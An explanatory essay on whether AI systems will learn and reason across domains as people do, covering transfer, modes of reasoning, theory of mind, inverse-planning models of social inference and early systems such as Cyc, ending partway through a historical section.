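# Whether and when AI will learn and reason across domains as people do

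## What it means to learn and reason across domains

Cross-domain learning is the use of knowledge from one area, or domain, to learn or solve problems in another with little new data. A domain can be almost anything people know or do, such as cooking, arithmetic, car repair or friendship. People do this all their lives. They also reason in several distinct ways, often about the same problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for decades about whether machines can match people at this and, if so, how long it will take. Understanding the disagreement requires a few concepts from psychology and philosophy, and a rough idea of how today's AI systems learn.

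### Transfer and breadth

Psychologists call it transfer when someone applies what they learned in one domain to another. For example, a cook may learn, over years of big family dinners, to start the slowest dish first and do the chopping while it simmers. When she moves house for the first time, she books the van before anything else, because it has the longest wait, and packs in the meantime. Nobody taught her to plan a move, but she needed almost no practice because she had learned in the kitchen how to order the work.

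Cross-domain learning is measured by how much new data or practice a system needs when an area is new to it, not by how many areas it performs well in. A machine might plan dinners and house moves equally well because its builders trained it on a million dinners and then on a million moves. On a list of abilities, it would look at least as good as the cook. But the second skill took as much training as the first, and the builders would need a million more examples to teach it to plan funerals.

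Machine-learning engineers have long used a modest version of the cook's trick, called transfer learning. For example, they take a program that has learned to recognise cars in photographs and train it further on trucks, so that it does not have to start from nothing. But cars and trucks are similar, and the argument about AI and people is mostly about wider jumps, like the one from the kitchen to the removal van.

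People are not especially reliable at applying what they learn in one domain to a very different one, either. Schools once taught Latin and mathematics partly on the theory that these subjects strengthened reasoning in general. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth disputed this, arguing that transfer depends on the elements the old and new situations share. In later experiments, which Gentner reviews in *Analogy* (2025), people who had a useful earlier case in memory mostly failed to think of it when a new problem shared its underlying structure. They tended to recall cases that merely looked similar.

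Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like ordinary life, so Trench and Minervino (2015) used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them for a persuasive analogy to fit a new situation. 70% of participants drew on the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when the surface resemblance was low. Gentner notes that experts do better within their own field. If these findings carry over to everyday skills such as cooking, many people who are good at one task don't apply what they know to a different one, so "as people do" is a lower bar than it sounds.

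### Six modes of reasoning and one lamp

A mode of reasoning is a way of getting from what one knows to a conclusion. Six modes matter here, and a lamp that will not light can illustrate all of them.

Suppose Maria presses the switch on her desk lamp and nothing happens. She knows that no socket in the study has power when the study's circuit breaker is off. She finds that the breaker is off, and the lamp is plugged into a study socket, so she concludes that the lamp has no power. This is deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are true.

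Suppose instead that she has not looked at the breaker but remembers that nine of the last ten lamps to fail in her house had a burnt-out bulb. She concludes that this one probably does too. This is induction, which draws conclusions that go beyond the observed cases or frequencies, and those conclusions can be wrong even when every observation is right.

Or she notices that the fridge has gone quiet and the oven clock is blank. She has no statistics on quiet fridges, but a power cut would explain the lamp, the fridge and the clock together, so she concludes that there is one. This is abduction, inferring the explanation that best accounts for an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes it from induction by its appeal to explanation. Induction rests on frequencies alone, while abduction may use frequencies but also considers what would explain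 them. The border is disputed, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special case of abduction.

Two features of abduction make it hard to mechanise. First, new information can overturn a conclusion without showing any earlier premise to be false. If Maria sees the neighbours' windows lit, the fridge is still quiet and the clock still blank, but a tripped main breaker is now the better explanation. Second, abduction can only select from the explanations somebody has thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the selected explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". If the cat has chewed through the cord and Maria never considers the cat, she won't find the right explanation however carefully she compares bulbs and breakers.

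People draw an analogy when they find the same system of relations in two sets of things, which need not resemble each other. Gentner uses the example of electric current, which people often think about as if it were water in a pipe. The wire corresponds to the pipe and the current to the flow of water, so a break in Maria's cord should act like a blockage in the pipe and stop current from reaching anything past it. That inference is good, but the analogy also implies that a cut cord will leak electricity onto the carpet, which it won't. Maria still has to check inferences from the analogy against what she knows about lamps.

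Causal reasoning is about what would change if someone intervened. *Causal Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines X as causally related to Y if and only if an intervention that changes X will change Y. If Maria changes only the bulb in a lamp that won't light, and the lamp then lights, the old bulb was the problem. Goddu and Gopnik (2024) describe the same behaviour in a person faced with a door that won't open. The person can test each possible explanation, for example by checking the key or jiggling the knob, without knowing in detail how locks work.

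Seeing that something has happened supports different conclusions than making it happen. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who sees the lights on in a house can infer that somebody is home, but not if they have just switched the lights on themselves. A program that had learned only that lit windows and occupied houses go together could not tell these cases apart. The distinction also matters for counterfactuals, which are imagined alternatives to what happened. Suppose a faulty heater overloaded a circuit and tripped the breaker, turning off a lamp. To work out whether the lamp would be lit if the breaker had jammed, a person should keep the overload in the imagined world and change only the breaker, rather than reason that an untripped breaker means there was no overload.

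Mental simulation is running a model of a situation in the head, from a starting point to an outcome. Maria pictures the current leaving the socket, climbing the cord and passing through the switch, and asks herself where it could stop. Hegarty (2004) describes how the inventor Nikola Tesla claimed to run a new device in his head for weeks to see which parts would wear. She treats this as an anecdote, but cites later studies with more objective evidence that people sometimes reason about mechanical things this way. How often they do is less clear. People make characteristic mistakes about physical objects that an accurate simulation should not produce, and one proposed explanation is that they simulate only part of the scene to save effort.

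These modes overlap in use. Simulation is one way to answer a counterfactual question, and an analogy with a hose can suggest a possible explanation to evaluate by abduction. From here on, "integration" means using several modes on the same problem and sharing results between them. Maria does this in a minute or so with a dead lamp, and nobody can fully explain how. AI100's *How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries*, part of a 2021 Stanford-based study, calls the related process by which people combine information from different senses and sources "largely mysterious".

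### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne test

Maria can predict what the lamp will do from facts about the lamp, but predicting what Maria will do requires knowing what she believes, which may be wrong. If her housemate unplugged the lamp while she was out, she will come home and press the switch anyway. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The phrase comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Some researchers argue that this ability draws on several modes of reasoning at once, which is why it has become a test case for machines.

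A false-belief test checks whether a subject predicts a person's actions from that person's false belief rather than from the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the method in 1983. In the best-known version, from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), an experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who points to the box has answered from the facts and ignored what Sally believes.

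The experimenters also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning, to rule out wrong answers from children who had lost track of the story. They then repeated the scene with the marble ending up in the experimenter's pocket. All 61 children answered these control questions correctly both times. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both, and all 16 pointed to where the marble actually was. The autistic group had the highest average mental age of the three, so Baron-Cohen and colleagues argued that the failure was specific to understanding beliefs and had little to do with general ability.

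But four autistic children passed, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now describes theory of mind in autism as seriously delayed, a weaker claim than saying it is absent. Across the cultures psychologists have studied, children in general go from consistently answering wrong to consistently answering right, typically in the preschool years. Whether infants have some earlier grasp of false belief is disputed.

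The Sally-Anne test covers a narrow part of social understanding. Wellman and Liu (2004) gave preschoolers in North America and Europe a set of related tasks. The children found it easiest to understand that two people can want different things. They found it progressively harder to understand that people can hold different beliefs, that someone can be ignorant of a fact, that someone can hold a false belief (which the Sally-Anne test measures), and that a person can feel one thing and show another. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. A child who passes the Sally-Anne test therefore still has a lot to learn about people. The child also has a good deal of other social knowledge, which a machine that passes might lack.

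### How a large language model learns

The current debate centres on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and reason in steps. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable settings. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings to make the correct word more likely. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the later stages. Developers train the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. They also have people rank its answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the first model to score well with the second. In mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that a computer has checked.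 A model trained this way can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which it produces the next, so it can split a problem up, try an approach and correct an error. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that networks of the usual design can solve a strictly larger class of problems with intermediate steps than without them.

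Researchers dispute whether this counts as reasoning. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that a purely statistical system lacks the causal expectations people bring to the world, and so cannot do everything human reasoners do. Kempt and Lavie accept that the models lack grounding in experience and that their reasoning is brittle as a result, but they still count it as reasoning. They would rather ask whether it is "human-level" than whether it is "human-like". That is sensible for many purposes, since an employer, for example, cares about the result. It is harder to apply to cross-domain learning, where it also matters how the system reached the result. A right answer counts as transfer if the system reached it with little new data, but not if it recalled the answer from training.

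This is hard to establish with language models because their training text touches nearly every subject. Gentner describes an early case. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's model GPT-3 did quite well compared with people on a set of analogy problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tried similar problems that were not in the training data, and both GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 did substantially worse than people. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but it is still hard to find problems that are new to a model.

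### Three questions about the human level

People who seem to disagree about AI reaching the human level are often answering different questions: whether a machine could do it in principle, whether present methods (chiefly large language models and their extensions) will get there, and when it will happen. Somebody can think that the brain is a physical system whose work a machine could in principle do, and still think that language models are a dead end. Those who expect present methods to succeed may not know whether it will take three years or thirty, because the date also depends on money, chips, electricity and what governments allow.

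According to Kempt and Lavie, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) allow that human thought may be computation in theory, but claim to prove that recreating it by computational means is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow impossibly large even under idealised conditions. On this view, a machine mind is conceivable, but nobody could build one this way. Kempt and Lavie reply that models which can already correct their own mistakes may have more capacity than the argument implies. Their reply does not refute the claimed proof, but it suggests that AI may be able to gain a great deal of useful ability without achieving what the proof rules out, and most forecasts concern useful ability.

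"Human level" also needs care, because it may mean the level of a typical adult, of an expert, or of every worker in every job. A machine that matches a typical adult can get the gist of a tenancy agreement, and one that matches an expert can catch the clause that a housing lawyer would catch. A machine that matches every worker can do both and also repair the boiler in the property, which requires a robot body. Because a machine that meets this last standard also meets the other two, a forecaster who uses it should give the latest date, even if she agrees with her colleagues about everything else. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but each forecaster still decides how many tasks and which people. Surveys also define human level differently, so their dates can be compared only when their definitions are similar.

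## The argument that understanding people takes several kinds of reasoning

People seem to use several kinds of reasoning at once to understand each other. A machine that can't combine them may misread people, and may fall short of human intelligence in other areas too. This is one reason to doubt that present methods will reach the human level. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a version of this argument in a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

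### Selman and the soccer player on a bicycle

In *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, an interview with Selman, Jolene Creighton (2018) says that both people and the AI of the time could recognise soccer players when they were kicking a ball around a field. But a person who sees somebody in a soccer outfit riding a bike down a city street can also infer that the cyclist plays soccer, and she thought that AI probably couldn't. She calls this inference an "abductive process". The interview's main example is in Creighton's own words, as is most of the text, which quotes Selman only a few times. She also paraphrases his view that people typically reason by induction, deduction and abduction, not by recognising patterns, and that machines need to do the same if they are to explain their answers as well as predict.

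Selman claims less in his direct quotes. He says machines are "far beyond what humans can do" in some ways, such as in certain areas of mathematics, but that in "the standard reasoning that humans are good at, they are not there yet". He adds that researchers measure reasoning programs by how many facts they can combine quickly, and that this number had grown from 200 or 300 to millions in about 25 years.

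This measure doesn't fit the cyclist example very well. Working out that he plays soccer takes only a handful of facts, but several kinds of reasoning. Most people who wear soccer kit play soccer, so he probably does too, which is induction. Players need a way to get to the pitch and a bike would do, which is reasoning about means and ends. A match that afternoon would explain the kit and the bike together better than a fancy-dress party would, which is abduction. A program that combined millions of facts by deduction alone might still fail to reach that conclusion.

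As a test, the cyclist has aged badly. The training text of a large language model includes plenty of people who cycle to matches, so a right answer today could come from recall. But the example does show what the argument is about. Neither Selman nor Creighton sets that argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

- Premise 1: People understand one another by combining several modes of reasoning.
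- Premise 2: No single mode would be enough.
- Conclusion: Machines that lack the combination will fall short of people, both socially and in general.

The conclusion is conditional, so someone could accept all of it and still think that today's machines combine these kinds of reasoning. Whether they do is a matter for testing.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, make a fuller case for the "in general" part, drawing on computer vision. One of their pictures shows a room with a dog, a person with a kettle, and a ketchup bottle standing on its cap. People can tell that water is about to come out of the kettle, and that somebody turned the bottle over so that gravity would bring the ketchup down. They can also tell that the dog is on a glass table, because otherwise it would be floating. None of this is visible in the pixels. Zhu and colleagues argue that a machine needs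 to reason jointly about five such invisible things (function, physics, intent, causality and utility), and that a machine which did so could solve many tasks with little training data, which would be cross-domain learning. Their description of existing machines is out of date, because engineers at the time usually trained a vision system on masses of data for one narrow task, but this doesn't affect their claim about what understanding a scene requires.

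### Rules, simulation and goals

Psychologists have several accounts of how people understand each other's minds, and each relies mainly on a different mode of reasoning. Wimmer and Perner's original false-belief story, which has the same plot as the Sally-Anne test, is a convenient way to compare them. In the story, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out.

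According to theory-theory, a child answers by applying something like a scientific theory of the mind. She has acquired concepts such as belief and desire, and rules that connect them, such as that people look for a thing where they believe it is. She deduces from the rules and the facts of the story that Maxi will go to the blue cupboard. According to simulation theory, she uses her own mind as a model of Maxi's, so she doesn't need the rules. She pretends that she left chocolate in the blue cupboard and went out, and notices where she would look.

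Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue that both accounts leave out the hard part, which is deciding which facts to consider. Rules about minds have endless exceptions. Someone who has been told a fact usually knows it, but Maxi may not if he wasn't listening or thought his mother was joking. Simulation doesn't need a complete list of rules, but the child still has to decide which facts about Maxi to include. If Maxi knows that his mother always tidies food into the green cupboard, he may well look there first, but neither account explains how the child decides whether to consider this.

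One-year-olds may use a simpler method. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that infants take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation by assuming that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. Suppose a woman walks around a table to reach a toy. If somebody then takes the table away, the infant should expect her to walk straight across, and can do so without attributing any beliefs or desires to her. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, summarise experiments in which infants who knew any two of the environment, the action and the goal could infer the third, even when the "agents" were flat moving shapes.

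But teleological reasoning alone wrongly predicts that Maxi will go to the green cupboard, because the chocolate is there and going there would be efficient. To predict that he will go to the blue one, the child has to work out what would be efficient if the world were as Maxi thinks it is. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that explaining actions by beliefs develops out of the earlier, purely teleological kind of explanation. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* discusses a related proposal that a false-belief test requires both teleology and an appreciation of different perspectives, and that these two mechanisms depend on different brain regions.

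This is decent support for Premise 2, because it gives a specific task and a reason why one mode fails at it. Premise 1 is harder to establish, because the researchers whose work best supports it tend to argue that one mode is the main one. In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) defend teleology as an account of how we ordinarily understand intentional actions and treat theory-theory and simulation theory as competitors. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) likewise lists inference, mental simulation and inverse planning as different hypotheses about how people understand actions. Adding up the evidence each camp has collected against the others is not enough to show that people use all of these modes.

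### Inverse planning, with a worked example

Inverse planning puts the teleological idea into mathematical form. It starts from a person's actions and works back to the goals and beliefs that would make those actions sensible. Baker and colleagues describe this as running the principle of rationality in reverse, and note that it is much harder than planning actions from a goal, because many different states of mind could lead to the same action. A woman who stops in the street, turns around and runs may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished one errand and remembered another. The observer needs strong expectations about what people are likely to want to narrow down the explanations.

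In their 2009 model, the agent moves through a simple maze. Each step has a cost, diagonal steps cost more because they are longer, and the costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. The model assumes that the agent usually picks the cheapest route but sometimes doesn't, since real people dither and make mistakes. This gives the probability of each action for each possible goal. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) states as:

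P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

After an observer sees an agent act, the probability that the agent has a particular goal is proportional to the likelihood multiplied by the prior. The likelihood is how probable the action would be if the agent had that goal. The prior is how probable the goal was before the observer saw anything. The same rule works for combinations of goals and beliefs.

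This example and its numbers are invented. Ann keeps biscuits in the kitchen cupboard. While she is out, her flatmate Tom moves them to a drawer. Ann comes home, opens the cupboard and looks puzzled. Tom considers three hypotheses about her.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of going to the cupboard | Likelihood of then looking puzzled | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants biscuits, thinks they are in the cupboard | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3240 | 0.93 |
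| Wants biscuits, knows they are in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Wants a cup | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.347. Dividing each product by this total gives the final probabilities, so the first hypothesis ends at 0.324 / 0.347, or about 0.93. Ann's walk to the cupboard contributes very little, because people go to cupboards for cups too. If Tom stopped after the walk, the cup would still be slightly ahead, at 0.52 against 0.47. The puzzled look matters much more, since it is 16 times as likely if Ann expected biscuits as if she wanted a cup.

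Tom needs several kinds of reasoning to get the numbers. He gets the even split between biscuits and cups by induction, from what Ann has usually wanted when she came home. He gets the split between 0.45 and 0.05 mostly by deduction. If Ann could learn of the move only by seeing it or hearing about it, and she did neither, then she doesn't know. The 0.05 allows for the chance that somebody told her.

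Tom gets the likelihoods of Ann going to the cupboard from teleological reasoning about efficient means, adjusted for what she believes. The cupboard is the sensible place to go for a cup, or for biscuits she thinks are there, but not for biscuits she knows are in the drawer. For the puzzled look, Tom can use mental simulation, imagining that he opens the door and finds a bare shelf where the biscuits should be. He uses causal reasoning to order the events. What Ann wants and believes leads her to the cupboard, and what she finds there causes the look. Bayes' rule then combines the numbers, and Tom uses abduction when he settles on the first hypothesis as the best explanation of everything he saw.

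Like Maria with the chewed cord, though, he can only choose among the explanations he has thought of. Ann would also look puzzled if she had hidden Tom's birthday present behind the biscuits and found it gone, but he would still end up 93% sure that she wanted a biscuit.

### How well the models match people

The 2009 model assumed that agents know everything about their surroundings, so it couldn't represent a false belief like Ann's. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed that assumption. In its example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of these events judge that he wanted Mexican food most and believed that a Mexican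 truck was probably behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

Baker and colleagues tested 73 such scenarios, comparing people's average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. One simpler model assumed that the agent's beliefs are always true, and another that walking takes no effort. The third did not represent minds and went directly from cues in the agent's movement to a judgement. In a second experiment, people watched an agent search for his favourite food cart and had to infer the locations of three carts that only the agent could see. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

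| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing one part of the model also worsens judgements that don't obviously depend on it. The version that can't represent false beliefs gets desires wrong more often, because a detour around a building makes little sense unless the student hoped to find something there. This is good evidence that people's judgements about beliefs and desires depend on each other. But the movement-cue model matched people's belief ratings in the first experiment about as well as the full model did, which is a problem for the view that only reasoning about minds could match them.

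Inverse planning also says nothing about relationships unless somebody adds them. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, did so in six experiments with 1,554 participants. In one of their stories, two people at a food truck can walk away, fetch a knife and divide a burrito, or bite from the same burrito. Taking bites from the same burrito saves the trouble of finding a knife, but would be uncomfortable for two people who hardly know each other. The model therefore gives every action a cost with two parts:

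cost = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how far the action exposes people to each other, I is how intimate they are, and γ controls how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. With invented values of 10 for risk and 1 for γ, the discomfort of biting the same burrito would be 9 for two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, but only 1 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9.

Participants reasoned much as the model predicts. When formal acquaintances shared food, participants took it as stronger evidence that the pair really wanted the food. When they didn't know the relationship, they took biting the same burrito as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. The full model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at about 0.99. Without the discomfort term, the model couldn't infer a relationship. A model with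 only discomfort got the direction right but didn't capture the effects of hunger or of a knife being hard to get. The weights that Chen and colleagues estimated from food stories also predicted judgements about sharing a sleeping bag or confiding the details of a breakup, with a correlation of 0.98.

These results show that people combine what they know about relationships with what they know about wants and effort. It is less clear that the results show an extra mode of reasoning, because the model treats a relationship as one more factor in the same planning calculation. Someone could describe this as two modes of reasoning combined, which would make Premise 2 true, or as one mode that uses more knowledge about the world, which would make it doubtful. Choosing between these descriptions requires an independent way to count modes, and nobody in this literature seems to have offered one.

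### Remembered cases, norms and agreement

People also understand others by comparing them with people they already know. A girl who once saw her brother look for a toy their mother had moved could match him to Maxi and the toy to the chocolate, and so predict what Maxi will do without a general theory of belief. Rabkina (2024), in *Human-Like Learning of Social Reasoning via Analogy*, argues that children learn social reasoning this way and that AI systems should too. If she is right, the other modes of reasoning might get their material from analogy. But the experiments in Gentner's review found that people mostly recall cases that look similar on the surface, so a child who relies on analogy should often recall the wrong case.

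Norms and roles make it unnecessary to infer some of what other people are thinking. A diner doesn't need to know a waiter's private desires to expect him to bring the menu. *The core cognitive bases of human sociality* (2020), from a research group at ELTE, a university in Budapest, distinguishes "naive sociology", which supplies general expectations about groups and what their members know, from theory of mind, which adjusts those expectations to the individual in the moment. If the waiter walks out with his coat on in the middle of an order, the diner can no longer rely on his role to predict what he will do and has to start thinking about what he wants.

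Apperly and colleagues think all these resources still don't explain how people come up with a particular thought to attribute to someone. Any behaviour fits an unlimited number of beliefs. Maxi, for example, might believe that his chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. People are also not fully rational, so an observer has to decide which of their actions reflect what they want and which are mistakes, and logic alone can't settle this. Apperly and colleagues propose that people first rule out whole classes of thoughts, such as Anna Karenina having an opinion about smartphones. A few plausible candidates then come to mind, and people select the most appropriate one.

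Years of dealing with other people shape which ideas come to mind and which seem appropriate. In an example from Apperly and colleagues, a secretary called Bruno has to choose a birthday present for the head of his department. He thinks she would like a wine-tasting class best, but it might be awkward to advertise her fondness for alcohol in an office where some people don't drink, so he buys opera tickets. Apperly and colleagues say that reading minds is similar, in that a good answer is one that a group of people, including the person in question, would accept if they had time to discuss it. They call this asynchronous coordination, because people coordinate with others even when they are thinking alone.

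Their evidence comes mostly from differences between people. Nearly all adults have the concepts of belief and desire, yet some are persistently better at reading others, and language ability and mental control don't explain the difference. They also describe a study by Yeung (2024) in which 20 adults in each condition chose the best interpretation of a picture of a man with his daughter. With no context, 60% said that he was focused on what she was saying and 20% that he was worried about news he had to give her. Among those told that he had invited her out to announce a divorce, the figures were 20% and 80%. Older adults, unlike younger ones, tended to say that he was annoyed with her.

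If this account is right, Premise 1 is true but incomplete. A person could be good at deduction, simulation and the other kinds of reasoning, and still be bad at understanding people because the wrong candidates come to mind. Apperly and colleagues make the same criticism of inverse planning. They say it has succeeded only in highly constrained "toy" worlds, where the researchers decide in advance what anyone could believe or want.

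### Whether a machine needs separate modes

The argument draws one conclusion about understanding people and another about reasoning in general, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Apperly and colleagues observe that workplaces which select strongly for academic ability still contain people with very different social skills. Academic ability and social skill may diverge even more in machines, and Selman himself thinks that machines are far ahead in parts of mathematics. A machine with poor social skills wouldn't match people on every cognitive task, since understanding people is one of them, but it could still be an excellent chemist. The general conclusion needs something like the claim by Zhu and colleagues that understanding kettles and glass tables requires the same joint reasoning.

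A bigger problem for both halves of the argument is that even if people do use several modes, a machine might not need a separate part for each one, because a single trained network could acquire them all. The research on people doesn't rule this out. Baker and colleagues state that their 2017 theory describes what people compute, not how they compute it. Any system that gets the same answers over the same range of cases would satisfy the theory, whether or not an engineer could find a planner inside it.

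The biscuit example shows how a network might do it. Tom used several modes to estimate his nine numbers because he had only one case, Ann's, to go on. If he had watched a hundred thousand people come home to missing biscuits, he could have got every number by counting. A language model's training text describes many people who look for things in the wrong place, misunderstand each other, and buy presents with the neighbours in mind. A network predicting the next word in such stories will do better if it keeps track of what each character knows. Training could therefore produce something that works like theory of mind, even though nobody designed it.

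Some of the research that seemed to favour separate parts also supports this. Chen and colleagues used language models to list what the two people at the food truck might have done instead and to score how risky each alternative was, but kept a separate probabilistic model for the inference. So a network trained on text supplied much of the social knowledge that would be hardest to write down by hand. Apperly and colleagues raise the possibility that a neural network could similarly generate plausible thoughts, with a formal process selecting among them. Their standard of success, agreement among people, also seems to suit language models, since a system trained on what huge numbers of people write might be quite good at predicting what people would agree on. But agreement among people in general isn't enough when groups disagree, as the older and younger adults did about the same picture.

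Defenders of the original argument can reply that behaviour learned from text may fail in situations the text doesn't cover. A network could learn that characters in stories usually search in the old place, without representing what anyone believes, and it would pass the Sally-Anne test and most of its variants. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, ask whether models trained on text share people's causal understanding of other minds, or are closer to "great memorization machines". The movement-cue model in the food-truck study is a small example of this danger. It did as well as the full model on beliefs in the first experiment. For the hidden carts, it did much worse, even after the researchers fitted a new set of 48 weights to people's answers. The full model worked on the new task, although its designers hadn't built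 it for that.

This reply is plausible, but its strength depends on how much the training text covers. The movement-cue model had only a few simple features. A large language model has far more, and may have had to find general rules because it couldn't store every case. Testing it on more stories about biscuits won't show whether it did, but several other kinds of evidence could.

One test is to change a familiar story so that a character knows something different, while keeping most of the words the same. If the cupboard has a glass door and Ann can see from the hall that it is empty, we shouldn't expect her to search it for biscuits. A system that has learned only the usual ending will predict that she searches there anyway. The changed stories have to be new, because developers can train on published ones. People should take the same test, since they make mistakes too.

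Another test is whether a system's judgements depend on each other in the way people's do. If testers tell it that two people bit from the same burrito, then add that the nearest knife was a long walk away, its estimate of their intimacy should drop by about as much as a person's does. Testers can vary hunger, distance and relationship in so many combinations that no text is likely to contain them all. They could also describe an imaginary society in a paragraph, such as one where sharing a cup seals a business deal, and ask about situations that the paragraph doesn't mention. This would also test cross-domain learning, because the system would have to apply what it knows about people to customs it has just read about.

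Researchers can also look inside the network for activity that seems to represent what Ann believes. If they find it, they can alter it and see whether the network's predictions of where she will go, what she will say and how she will feel change. If all three change together, the network is probably using one representation of her belief for several purposes, which is a form of integration even if its designers didn't intend it. If researchers have to alter different activity to change each prediction, the network seems more likely to be using a separate process for each.

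Success on these tests would be strong evidence against the claim that machines need separate modes of reasoning. Failure would be harder to interpret, because more or better training might fix it. Defenders of the claim would need to show that single networks keep failing in unfamiliar situations even as they get larger, while systems with separate reasoning parts and similar training succeed.

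## Attempts to combine kinds of reasoning in one machine, 1980s to 2022

Engineers built machines with separate reasoning parts for decades before large language models arrived. None came close to the range of an ordinary person. Some of the reasons came from the methods of the time, but others would affect any system that has to understand people, including a single network trained on text.

### Cyc and the facts that matter

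The most direct approach was to write down what everybody knows and have a program reason from it. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began the largest project of this kind, Cyc, in the 1980s. His staff wrote facts and rules of thumb in a formal logical language and checked each one by hand. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the total at tens of millions of entries and 2,000 person-years of work.

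To find out what needed writing down, Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet, "its" refers to the horse, but if "its roof" is still wet, "its" refers to the barn. So the staff had to record that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads. They then generalised these facts, recording that animals have heads, normally one each, and keep the same one for life.

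In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program has to work out whether the person is smiling. It needs only six rules, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant. The program assumes that the person isn't smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The contradiction shows that the person is smiling, or at least probably is, since the rules have exceptions.

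This works well with six rules, but with tens of millions the program first has to find the six that matter. According to figures Selman gave Creighton, the number of facts that reasoning programs could combine had doubled roughly every two years, but having more facts also makes it harder to choose among them. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc could derive tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step, and trillions of trillions in a few more. Nearly all would be useless, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had.

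Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *Why Machines Don't (yet) Reason Like People*, find the same weakness in theorem provers, programs that search for logical proofs. These programs have no way to select which conclusions to prove. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and a program could go on adding alternatives forever without breaking a rule of logic. People don't draw such conclusions, and sometimes they say that nothing follows. Even when someone supplies a sensible conclusion, finding a proof from many premises can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

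Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat writes that more than a million queries in a row reached it and timed out, so his team switched it off about a decade before the 2023 paper. Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster as a result, and there was no other effect.

Cyc relied on specialised reasoners, of which it had 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without first reasoning that Austin is in Texas. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc also divides its entries into contexts, which limit the facts that apply to a question. For example, Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts what shortcuts they used, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

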